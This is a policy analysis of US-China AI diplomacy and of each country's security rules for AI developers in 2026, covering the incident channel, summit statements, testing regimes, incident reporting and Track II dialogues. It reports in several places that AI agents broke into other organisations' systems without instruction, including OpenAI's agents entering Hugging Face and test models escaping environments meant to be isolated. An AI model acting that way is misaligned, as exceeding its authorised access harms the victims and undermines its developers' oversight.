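The two texts differ even less on the timing of the next exchange. The American wording, "by" November, left room for a meeting in October, while the Chinese wording, "in" November, fixed the month. Either way, the exchange was due by the end of November. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, so both governments evidently count the New York talks as the first.

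The two passages' omissions are more important than their contents. They do not define an incident, name the offices that would run the channel or give a date for opening it. If it took as long to set up as the 2015 hotline, it would start operating in August 2027. Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Neither passage mentions hacking, commits either government to refrain from any particular use of AI, sets a standard for testing or releasing models, or provides for inspections or penalties.

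The 2015 agreement at least prohibited a specific act. Under the September 2026 agreement, an American official could accuse China of little more than missing a meeting or failing to open a channel.

At the summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). This is separate from the AI channel, though the two could overlap. If an AI agent broke into a military network, officials would have to decide which line to use, with no guidance from the published texts.

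Opinions of the summit differed. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, argued in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make the current stability outlast the two leaders' personal warmth. The outcome on AI will depend on whether officials do the work that the presidents left to them.

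### What each president wanted

Asked in September about regulating advanced AI, Trump said he intended to "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail, according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. Mills also quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who reported "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting. That was a modest description of a summit at which the two governments had agreed on an incident channel, but Greer may have meant only that the presidents had added nothing to what Bessent and He had already settled.

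Xi called in Washington for AI to develop under human control, and he repeated the phrase in Shenzhen. It sounds more cautious than Trump's position, but Xi did not specify which systems he meant or what control would require, so a government could accept it without changing anything. The presidents may therefore differ less than their speeches suggest. Trump rejected regulation, but he accepted the same channel as Xi.

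The resulting text is closer to what Washington had wanted. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that on 28 September a foreign journalist asked Guo, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether China was changing its position. The journalist said that China had long favoured broad international rules, including ethical standards and procedures for keeping AI under human control, while the United States preferred a narrow approach limited to safety and warnings between particular parties. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep in touch with the United States through their dialogue.

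China seems to have decided that it can accept a narrow text and still pursue wider rules at the UN. The text does not prevent this, so China gave up little by accepting it. The dialogue's mandate also covers AI's "benefits", and China could use that word to complain about access to American chips, as it did in Geneva.

### Shenzhen, according to China

In October, officials on both sides were discussing whether to make cooperation on AI one of the results of the next summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, which Xi hosted. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two were friendly, holding hands and hugging briefly, but that their disputes over AI chips and export controls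 remained. The United States had tightened its restrictions on the chips three days before the meeting.

China published its official account the same day. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, attributed to Xi. He told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The only thing the account presents as agreed by both sides is to draw up an "action plan" for what China calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability, and it doesn't connect that plan to AI.

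A longer Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), gives more detail on what Trump said. It reports that he named farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as fields for closer cooperation. It uses the Chinese translation of "super intelligence" when reporting what Trump told Xi, but the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence when reporting what Xi said. This fits the idea that China tolerates the new name without adopting it.

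He Lifeng and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, attended the meeting. Neither Chinese account mentions guardrails, military uses of AI or the incident channel. Xi did praise the two countries' cooperation against telephone and online fraud and wanted to extend it. He did not link this cooperation to AI, but it shows that the two countries' police forces can already work together on some crimes committed over computer networks.

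### Shenzhen, according to American officials

The American account of Shenzhen comes mostly from television. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promoted an interview Trump gave from the city that covered super intelligence, among other subjects. It is unclear whether the White House also published a list of agreed results like the one from September.

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from another interview, which Trump gave to NBC on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi had discussed SI, were strongly interested in it, and thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails". He said they "didn't get into the definition". The article converts its dollar figures into yen and appears to be translated from Japanese, so the quotations may not be Trump's exact words.

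Even if the quotations are accurate, they do not support the article's headline that the two leaders agreed on guardrails. In the quotations, both leaders think guardrails would be good, but they have not discussed what those guardrails would be. According to the same article, Trump declared on the same day that he opposed strong regulation meant to control SI and would not allow it. He could hold both views if by guardrails he meant something very light. His support for guardrails may also have been only a remark in an interview.

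Bessent made a more specific claim on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at length, and his description contains at least two different rules. The first was that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this would apply even to a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself. The second was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An army could follow this rule by having a general approve an offensive and then letting software choose every target.

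Bessent did not explain which of those two rules the presidents had accepted, and most of the controversy about military AI concerns cases that fall between them. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

It is unclear whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described. Bessent spoke a day after returning from the trip, and his account is compatible with Xi's call for human control and with the 2024 nuclear statement. But he had an obvious interest in presenting the trip as a success, he is not responsible for the armed forces, and the Chinese accounts do not mention the subject. Most likely, the presidents discussed it in general terms and neither objected. That would be less than Biden and Xi achieved with their nuclear statement, which both governments published.

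The understanding would do little about cyberattacks in any case. China's civilian intelligence service, which US prosecutors linked to hacking in a December 2018 case, is not part of the military. Breaking into a system to copy files would hardly count as a major military operation. And when an AI agent attacks a company without being told to, there is no military decision for a human to take part in.

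Bessent did mention cyberattacks in the same interview, but as a reason to compete. He argued that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He saw no conflict between this and the agreement on military AI, though Beijing might well think his remark conflicts with a dialogue meant to reduce shared risks.

### The promised November exchange, and Miami

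It is unclear whether officials held the exchange that both governments had promised for November and, if they did, who attended and whether they discussed cybersecurity. The Chinese accounts of Shenzhen and the Reuters report of Bessent's interview do not mention such a meeting, although Bessent had led the previous round and was listing the trip's achievements.

The governments may also disagree about what would count as the "exchange" promised in the September texts. By a generous reading, the presidents' conversation about SI on 19 November was one. However, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) had described the November event as the "next round" of the dialogue, which suggests a meeting of officials like the one in New York. The presidents' conversation could not have settled who in each government would take the call when an AI agent breaks into a bank.

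Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In November, Reuters expected trade to be the main unfinished business there, particularly the planned tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of the tariff truce, which expires in January. If the truce failed, the AI dialogue would be at risk too, because it grew out of the same negotiations.

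### Where each commitment stands

These meetings have not produced a treaty. The September texts are political commitments in which each government announced what it would do, and either could change its mind without breaking any law. The 2015 agreement had the same legal status, so this alone does not make the new promises worthless. The interviews are a weaker basis because there is no agreed wording. In the table, "working" means there is public evidence of something happening.

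| Commitment | Source | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold government talks on AI | May summit, reported by Zhu | Political commitment | Working: one round took place in September |
| Hold another exchange by or in November | The White House and China's State Council | Political commitment in matching texts | Announced; unclear whether it took place |
| Set up a channel for AI incidents | The White House and China's State Council | Political commitment in matching texts | Announced; no published rules or opening date |
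| Call the technology "super intelligence" | White House announcement, reported by Berkowitz | None | Announced by the US only; China's texts still use "AI" |
| Sign a memorandum on military crisis communication | Xinhua | Political commitment to sign a document | Under negotiation when announced in September |
| Draw up an action plan for strategic stability | Xinhua | Political commitment | Announced; no published link to AI |
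| Keep AI under human control | Xi's proposal in Shenzhen, reported by Xinhua | None | Proposed by China; not presented as a joint commitment |
| Have "minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump's NBC interview, reported by BigGo Finance | None; no agreed text | Announced by Trump; undefined |
| Involve humans in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's CNBC interview, reported by AsiaOne | None; no agreed text | Announced by the US only; scope unclear |

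## What security rules has each country set for its own AI developers?

China regulates its AI developers by law, but its binding rules mostly cover the output of public chatbots and the security of company networks. The United States relies mainly on voluntary arrangements, although in June 2026 its government forced one company to withdraw two models for almost three weeks. Neither country has published a binding national rule requiring developers to test a model's hacking ability before releasing it.

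A Chinese company must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before it can offer a general chatbot to the public. Trump's executive order on AI includes a disclaimer that it imposes no such requirement on American companies. Despite China's existing requirements, when Trump rejected new AI rules before his September summit with Xi, he said this was "China's position also", according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

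### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It instructs federal agencies and places no duties on AI developers.

Trump gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the NSA, 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Because the process is classified, outsiders can't see how capable a model must be to qualify.

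The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a company can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. These partners may have the model for weeks before the public does, so the government could get access much earlier than 30 days before public release.

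Early access is meant to let defenders, such as banks, use a strong model to find and fix their own vulnerabilities before criminals have one as good. Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily coordinate their searches for vulnerabilities, confirm their findings and distribute patches in order of urgency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools, including covered models where appropriate.

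The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the decision to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI as significant. The decision also matters for the talks with China, because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well. That gives Beijing little reason to see the agency's tests as purely defensive, and the agency little reason to share them.

Trump relies on the Department of Justice to deal with misuse. In the June order, he told the attorney general to prioritize cases under existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers. This may deter criminals whom American police can reach. It does much less about AI agents that act without orders, because the main US hacking statute generally requires intent, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face.

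### Government tests under unpublished rules

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. It did not release the document, say how it would measure models or give a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests concern models' hacking capabilities.

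The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release anything about it.

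Some government testing began before the framework was final. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review, and the White House was publicly pressing Meta to join them. The published order does not let the government stop the release of a model that is worryingly good at hacking, but the government had already found another source for that power.

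### How Washington withdrew two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter". The department can use such a letter to require one company to get a licence for a particular product without first writing a general regulation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, which included letting a foreign person use them, even an Anthropic employee.

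Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter at the time. Lawyers questioned whether the letter was valid. Export control law governs transfers of sensitive technology, and Lutnick had stretched it to cover the mere use of a model, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

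The department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let some "trusted" domestic organisations use Mythos 5, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product ends up with the wrong people. Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime and planned to restore access on 1 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

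So the US government can take a model off the market within a day, at least when the developer keeps the model on its own machines. But the letter was an odd tool for this purpose because it restricted access by nationality. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using Mythos while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not. Such a letter would also be useless against a model whose weights are already public.

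### Is it a licensing system?

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues from the Anthropic and OpenAI cases that the programme is "voluntary" in name only, because OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional after what had happened to Anthropic.

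The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but a think tank on the right has made a similar criticism. On the day of OpenAI's limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the programme as an involuntary preapproval system.

Both cases predate the final framework, and two cases in one month are weak evidence of a permanent system. They do show that the government was willing to decide when a model could go on sale. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he objects to the lack of published criteria, court review and any role for Congress. He also worries that a president could favour friendly companies.

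His objection also matters for diplomacy. If American negotiators told China that the United States already screens its strongest models, China would have to decide how much to trust an assurance based on an arrangement that it cannot read and that the next president could drop.

### The accord that six companies signed

On 29 September, four days after Xi's state visit ended, Trump signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the same pledges the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

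Each company promised four layers of control over its most advanced models, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company would monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team would check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor would also check it. An independent committee of the board would receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

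In a clause responding to the summer's break-ins, the companies agreed to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Four of the six signatories had already acknowledged such incidents.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

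The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met with the companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene its board committee. Stan (2026) reports these details in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

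The schedule is awkward because the companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards those auditors will check. The companies will also write the standards and choose the auditors themselves. The accord could still help. A board that receives a written warning from an outsider finds it harder to claim ignorance, and an auditor might have asked why a supposedly isolated test environment had a working internet connection. As of early December, the companies had only promised to do these things.

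### State laws and Congress

Binding American rules for frontier developers are mainly state laws. The law firm Pillsbury reports that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and that a federal draft from June would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws.

California's law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they secure the weights of unreleased models. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The fine is up to $1 million per violation. Most incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so a break-in that only exposed some data probably would not count.

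Three main proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### China's amended Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature amended the country's 2016 Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026. The amended *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2025) mentions AI both as a way to improve cybersecurity and as a technology that itself needs to be secure.

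The main AI provision is Article 20, which Jin Xin, writing in the month the law took effect, quotes in full. It says the state supports AI research, promotes training data and computing power, improves ethical rules, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. The article gives duties only to the state, so a developer cannot break it, just as an American developer cannot break Trump's executive order. It does give regulators a firmer basis for stricter rules later. Like the article, the summary in China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025) begins with support for research.

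The parts of China's Cybersecurity Law that bind companies are older and more general. Article 23, which EdLaw's *网络安全法(2025修正)* reproduces from the official text, applies to every "network operator", a term broad enough to include any AI developer with an online service. Operators must guard against intrusion, prevent data theft and leaks, encrypt and back up important data, and keep network logs for at least six months. Because a model's weights are data, this article is the closest the law comes to a rule on protecting them, but it treats them the same as other data, such as a customer database.

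China's rule on logs could also help other countries. If an AI agent running in China broke into an American hospital, investigators would need records of what it had done. But the minimum period for keeping logs may be too short. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened, and logs kept only for the Chinese minimum might have been deleted by then.

The amendment also raised penalties. The maximum fine for failing to protect a network is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which regulators can impose only when the consequences are especially grave. Though large for a small business, that fine is very small for a large AI developer. Regulators can also suspend a service, which would hurt a large developer more.

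Article 77 now holds anyone abroad legally responsible for activities that endanger China's cybersecurity, and it allows China to impose sanctions if the consequences are grave, according to Zhang's *China* (Law Library of Congress, 2026). This could apply to an American laboratory whose AI agents accidentally entered a Chinese bank's systems. The United States has been able to impose sanctions for serious foreign hacking since President Obama's order of April 2015, so each government already has a way to punish the other's companies for an accident.

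### Reporting an incident within hours

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has set much tighter reporting deadlines than any American rule on AI. Its measures on cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to domestic and foreign companies that run networks in China, according to China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (2025). Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that three existing laws already required companies to report incidents. The measures specify how, to whom and how fast companies must report.

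In China, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a major cyber incident and most other network operators have four, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025). CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* mentions a 30-minute limit for the most serious events. Under the reporting measures, that limit applies to the supervising department when it passes a critical operator's report on to the national authorities. Minor incidents don't trigger these deadlines. A data leak, for example, must affect the personal information of at least a million people or be serious in some other way.

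The CAC defines an incident as an event that harms networks, systems or their data and has negative consequences for the country, society or the economy, according to DLA Piper (2025). The cause can be an attack, a software defect, human error or a natural disaster, so a victim can report a break-in by an AI agent without knowing whether anyone ordered it. It would be sensible for a US-China definition of an AI incident to allow this too, because nobody knew who was responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion during its first days.

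The regulator can also reduce or waive a company's liability if the company took reasonable precautions and reported on time, according to the law firm Linklaters. Without such a provision, a company that reports quickly mainly gives the authorities evidence against itself.

The Chinese system handles stray agents poorly because it relies on the victim to notice and report them. If a Chinese developer's agent entered a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it once it noticed. It is much less clear that the developer would have to report harm on someone else's network. The four-hour deadline for reporting starts only when the victim notices, and the victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing.

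American law has the same weakness, because its reporting duty also falls on the victim. A 2022 statute will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Infosecurity Magazine reported in late September 2026 that operators were still preparing for the detailed rules. In published answers about its own measures, the CAC calls incident reporting an international practice and names the United States among the places that require it, so China is unlikely to object to the principle of mandatory reporting.

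### What China tests before release

Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has required companies to complete a security assessment and submit a filing if they offer the Chinese public generative AI services that can influence public opinion. In practice, this includes nearly every general chatbot. The company does much of the testing itself and submits the results, and the authorities run their own checks before accepting the filing.

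Under a Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025, a company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The company must also write questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The risks include content that threatens state power or socialist values, discrimination, violations of trade secrets and personal rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None of these tests measures whether a model can find an unknown flaw in software such as the Linux kernel.

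The filing rule also doesn't apply to research, internal testing or services that the Chinese public can't use, so a Chinese laboratory could run the test that went wrong at OpenAI without telling the CAC.

China's official thinking about AI goes further than its binding rules. In September 2025 a national standards committee and several partners published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, under the CAC's guidance. It lists risks and suggested responses, but companies can ignore it without penalty. The first version, from 2024, warned that AI makes cyberattacks easier, for example by finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. The second puts more emphasis on the loss of human control and on flaws that spread through open models. It also proposes grading risks by a system's capability, where people use it and how widely. Most of these concerns would be familiar to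 American engineers who worked on the summer's incidents.

None of these Chinese rules was written specifically for AI agents, but companies that use agents still have general duties to protect networks and report incidents. An October 2026 proposal would cover some agent technology, but only as part of export controls. It is unclear whether any binding rule on testing agents is coming.

### Moonshot's own step

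The clearest Chinese safeguard against hacking in 2026 came from a Beijing company, Moonshot, which removed cyberattack material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it on 23 October. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

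Moonshot gave up performance that customers could have compared with that of its rivals, though no known Chinese rule required this. The model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Much of a model's hacking ability comes from ordinary skill at programming and persistent problem-solving, which no developer will want to remove.

On 4 November Moonshot published the weights, so anyone with the skill and money can now train the model further on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. The removal will mostly hinder people who lack either, which is still worthwhile given the FBI's warning about attackers with little expertise.

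### The two systems compared

The table covers national rules, plus California's law where no federal rule exists.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary government tests of hacking ability; framework final since August 2026 but unpublished | Compulsory assessment and filing for public services since August 2023; tests mainly concern content |
| Reporting of incidents | No federal duty specific to AI; California gives large developers 15 days for critical safety incidents | Compulsory for serious cyber incidents since November 2025, usually within one or four hours; not specific to AI |
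| Limits on access | Early release to trusted partners by agreement; one compulsory order, in force from 12 to 30 June 2026 | Companies may not offer the public a service that needs a filing and lacks one; no published limit based on hacking ability |
| Protection of model weights | No specific federal rule; California makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased models | General duty to prevent data theft; nothing specific to weights |
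| Penalties | None under the executive order or the accord; fines or prison for breaking export controls; up to $1 million per violation in California | Fines of up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law; suspension of services; possible sanctions on foreigners |

The US and Chinese systems look most alike in testing models before release, but this is also where they have least in common, because they test for different things. American officials want to know whether a model can hack into a bank, while Chinese officials mostly want to know what it will tell users about politics. If the two governments promised each other that developers would test models before release, both could say they were already complying without changing anything. A useful promise would have to name the ability that developers must test for, but the NSA's tests are secret.

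Incident reporting is a better starting point. Both countries accept that companies should tell the authorities about serious cyber incidents, and China has a working definition of such an incident that doesn't depend on blame. Neither country nationally requires developers to report harm caused by their AI agents, and each could add this requirement without revealing secrets to the other.

The two countries also have similar systems for handling vulnerabilities, though this may not help them cooperate. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The American clearinghouse also collects reports of flaws, but reporting is voluntary. Both systems can speed up repairs, but they also give officials early knowledge of flaws that their own country's hackers could use, and each government will suspect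 the other of using them this way.

Little public evidence exists about enforcement in either country. Jin's article on the Chinese law describes one case, which was about privacy and involved AI only incidentally. Regulators fined a Beijing company whose app had collected data about users' other apps and sought unnecessary access to their storage when they uploaded AI avatars. The CAC publishes lists of the AI services that have completed their filings but not of those it turned away, so outsiders can't tell how often the tests block a service. The American record consists mainly of the two episodes in June, for which the government published neither its evidence nor its criteria.

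Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, but release may be too late for the rules to begin. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other people's systems during the companies' own tests. China's filing rule would not have applied to those tests, and the American framework makes access voluntary. Of the national documents described here, the accord deals most directly with internal testing, but its signatories can break it without penalty.

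## What do companies and unofficial dialogues add?

AI companies often know more about an AI incident than any government does. OpenAI's staff, for example, worked out whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September 2026 the United States suggested that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information about attacks, but there is no public sign that China accepted the idea. Experts and former officials from the two countries have also met for years in Track II dialogues, where nobody speaks for a government. These have produced more detailed proposals on hacking than the official talks have, but their influence on governments is hard to demonstrate.

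### The "police themselves" proposal

Before the September talks, an anonymous source told Reuters that Washington had floated asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The Jerusalem Post carried the report as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Everything public about the proposal comes from this one source, and the report does not specify which companies would take part, what they would have to share or who would check.

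China's foreign, science and industry ministries and its internet regulator did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing is not known to have answered since. Two weeks later, on 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the US had proposed something different, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The texts published after the summit include a channel between governments but don't mention companies. China may have turned down the company plan, or Washington may have dropped it.

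Trump did praise "self-policing" a few days after the summit, when six American companies signed their accord. No Chinese company signed it.

### What companies could tell each other

If an American developer closes the account of a criminal who used its model to break into hospitals, the criminal can sign up the same day with a Chinese provider that knows nothing about the attacks. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes that the two countries share what they know about such people: the kinds of activity, sample prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour and possibly names. He also wants common limits on what models will help with, so that attackers cannot switch to the most permissive one.

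Sharing signs of misuse would help only with models that companies run on their own machines. Moonshot, for example, cannot see what people do with downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Companies could also compare how they test models. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, suggested discussing how best to organise red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave before its release, with clear limits on what each side shares. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026) gave the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, which it said would be worth sharing even with an adversary. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety that precisely. Safety and capability are also hard to separate in hacking, because a realistic test of whether a model can break into a bank may contain a working method for doing so.

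Accounts of incidents are the easiest information to share because companies can publish them. Chinese and American developers alike learned from Anthropic's July disclosure to check that a test environment meant to have no internet access really has none. But publication is too slow for an attack in progress, and the attacker can also read what is published.

Even rival American AI companies find closer cooperation difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, but in 2026 they only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

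### What stands in the way

American competition law generally allows rivals to warn each other about hackers, and a 2015 statute explicitly protects them when they do. But Congress let that statute lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025, then revived it for less than three months. The statute also excludes foreign powers, which could rule out a Chinese company under state control. American and Chinese laboratories would take a greater legal risk if they promised each other to hold back their models that are best at hacking, because a court could see this as competitors agreeing to limit what they sell.

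Export controls are a second problem. Under US rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, though published information is generally exempt. The rules are stricter for companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added Z.ai to that list in January 2025, eighteen months before Hugging Face used one of Z.ai's models to help investigate the break-in.

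Companies also have trade secrets to protect. A laboratory that explains how it detects hackers among its customers may also reveal how it detects customers who are distilling its model, which means training their own model on its answers. In June the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic. In July China's commerce ministry called American threats of sanctions over such copying a form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). Neither company's lawyers are likely to recommend exchanging security methods while that dispute lasts.

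The most specific obstacle is China's rules on vulnerabilities. They give a company two days to tell the industry ministry about a flaw in its own product, so Alibaba would have to report a flaw in its cloud software even if it had learned of it from an American laboratory. They also forbid giving details of an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the maker of the affected product. A Chinese company that found a flaw in Linux could therefore tell the Linux maintainers but not Anthropic.

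China takes these rules seriously. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a software component used worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

Vulnerability reports can also become part of the rivalry. According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then barred its staff from using the model.

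### What companies already share at home

American companies share security information mostly with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model abilities. US banks have had a centre for exchanging warnings about hackers since 1999. The clearinghouse in Trump's June order would add a government-run exchange for information about software flaws.

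In China, companies must report much of this information to the state. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that included red-team testing, but the commitments mainly concern each company's own conduct.

This difference would complicate any exchange between companies. An American company that warned a Chinese one would have to assume that the Chinese government might read the warning. Chinese companies have similar reasons for caution, since the NSA now helps decide which American models need testing. A private channel might therefore work much like an official one, except that it would be less clear who was reading the messages.

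### Fourteen rounds between Brookings and Tsinghua

The best-documented Track II dialogue on AI and national security began in October 2019. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs it with the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The dialogue had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

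Participants in an unofficial US-China dialogue described their methods in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years, which made it easier to speak freely. Each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail, to show the other that it took the dangers seriously. A country that thinks its rival is ignoring them has a reason to cut corners too. Participants also played war games about accidents with AI weapons. The designer, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, left open which country had caused the accident, and at in-person meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same teams.

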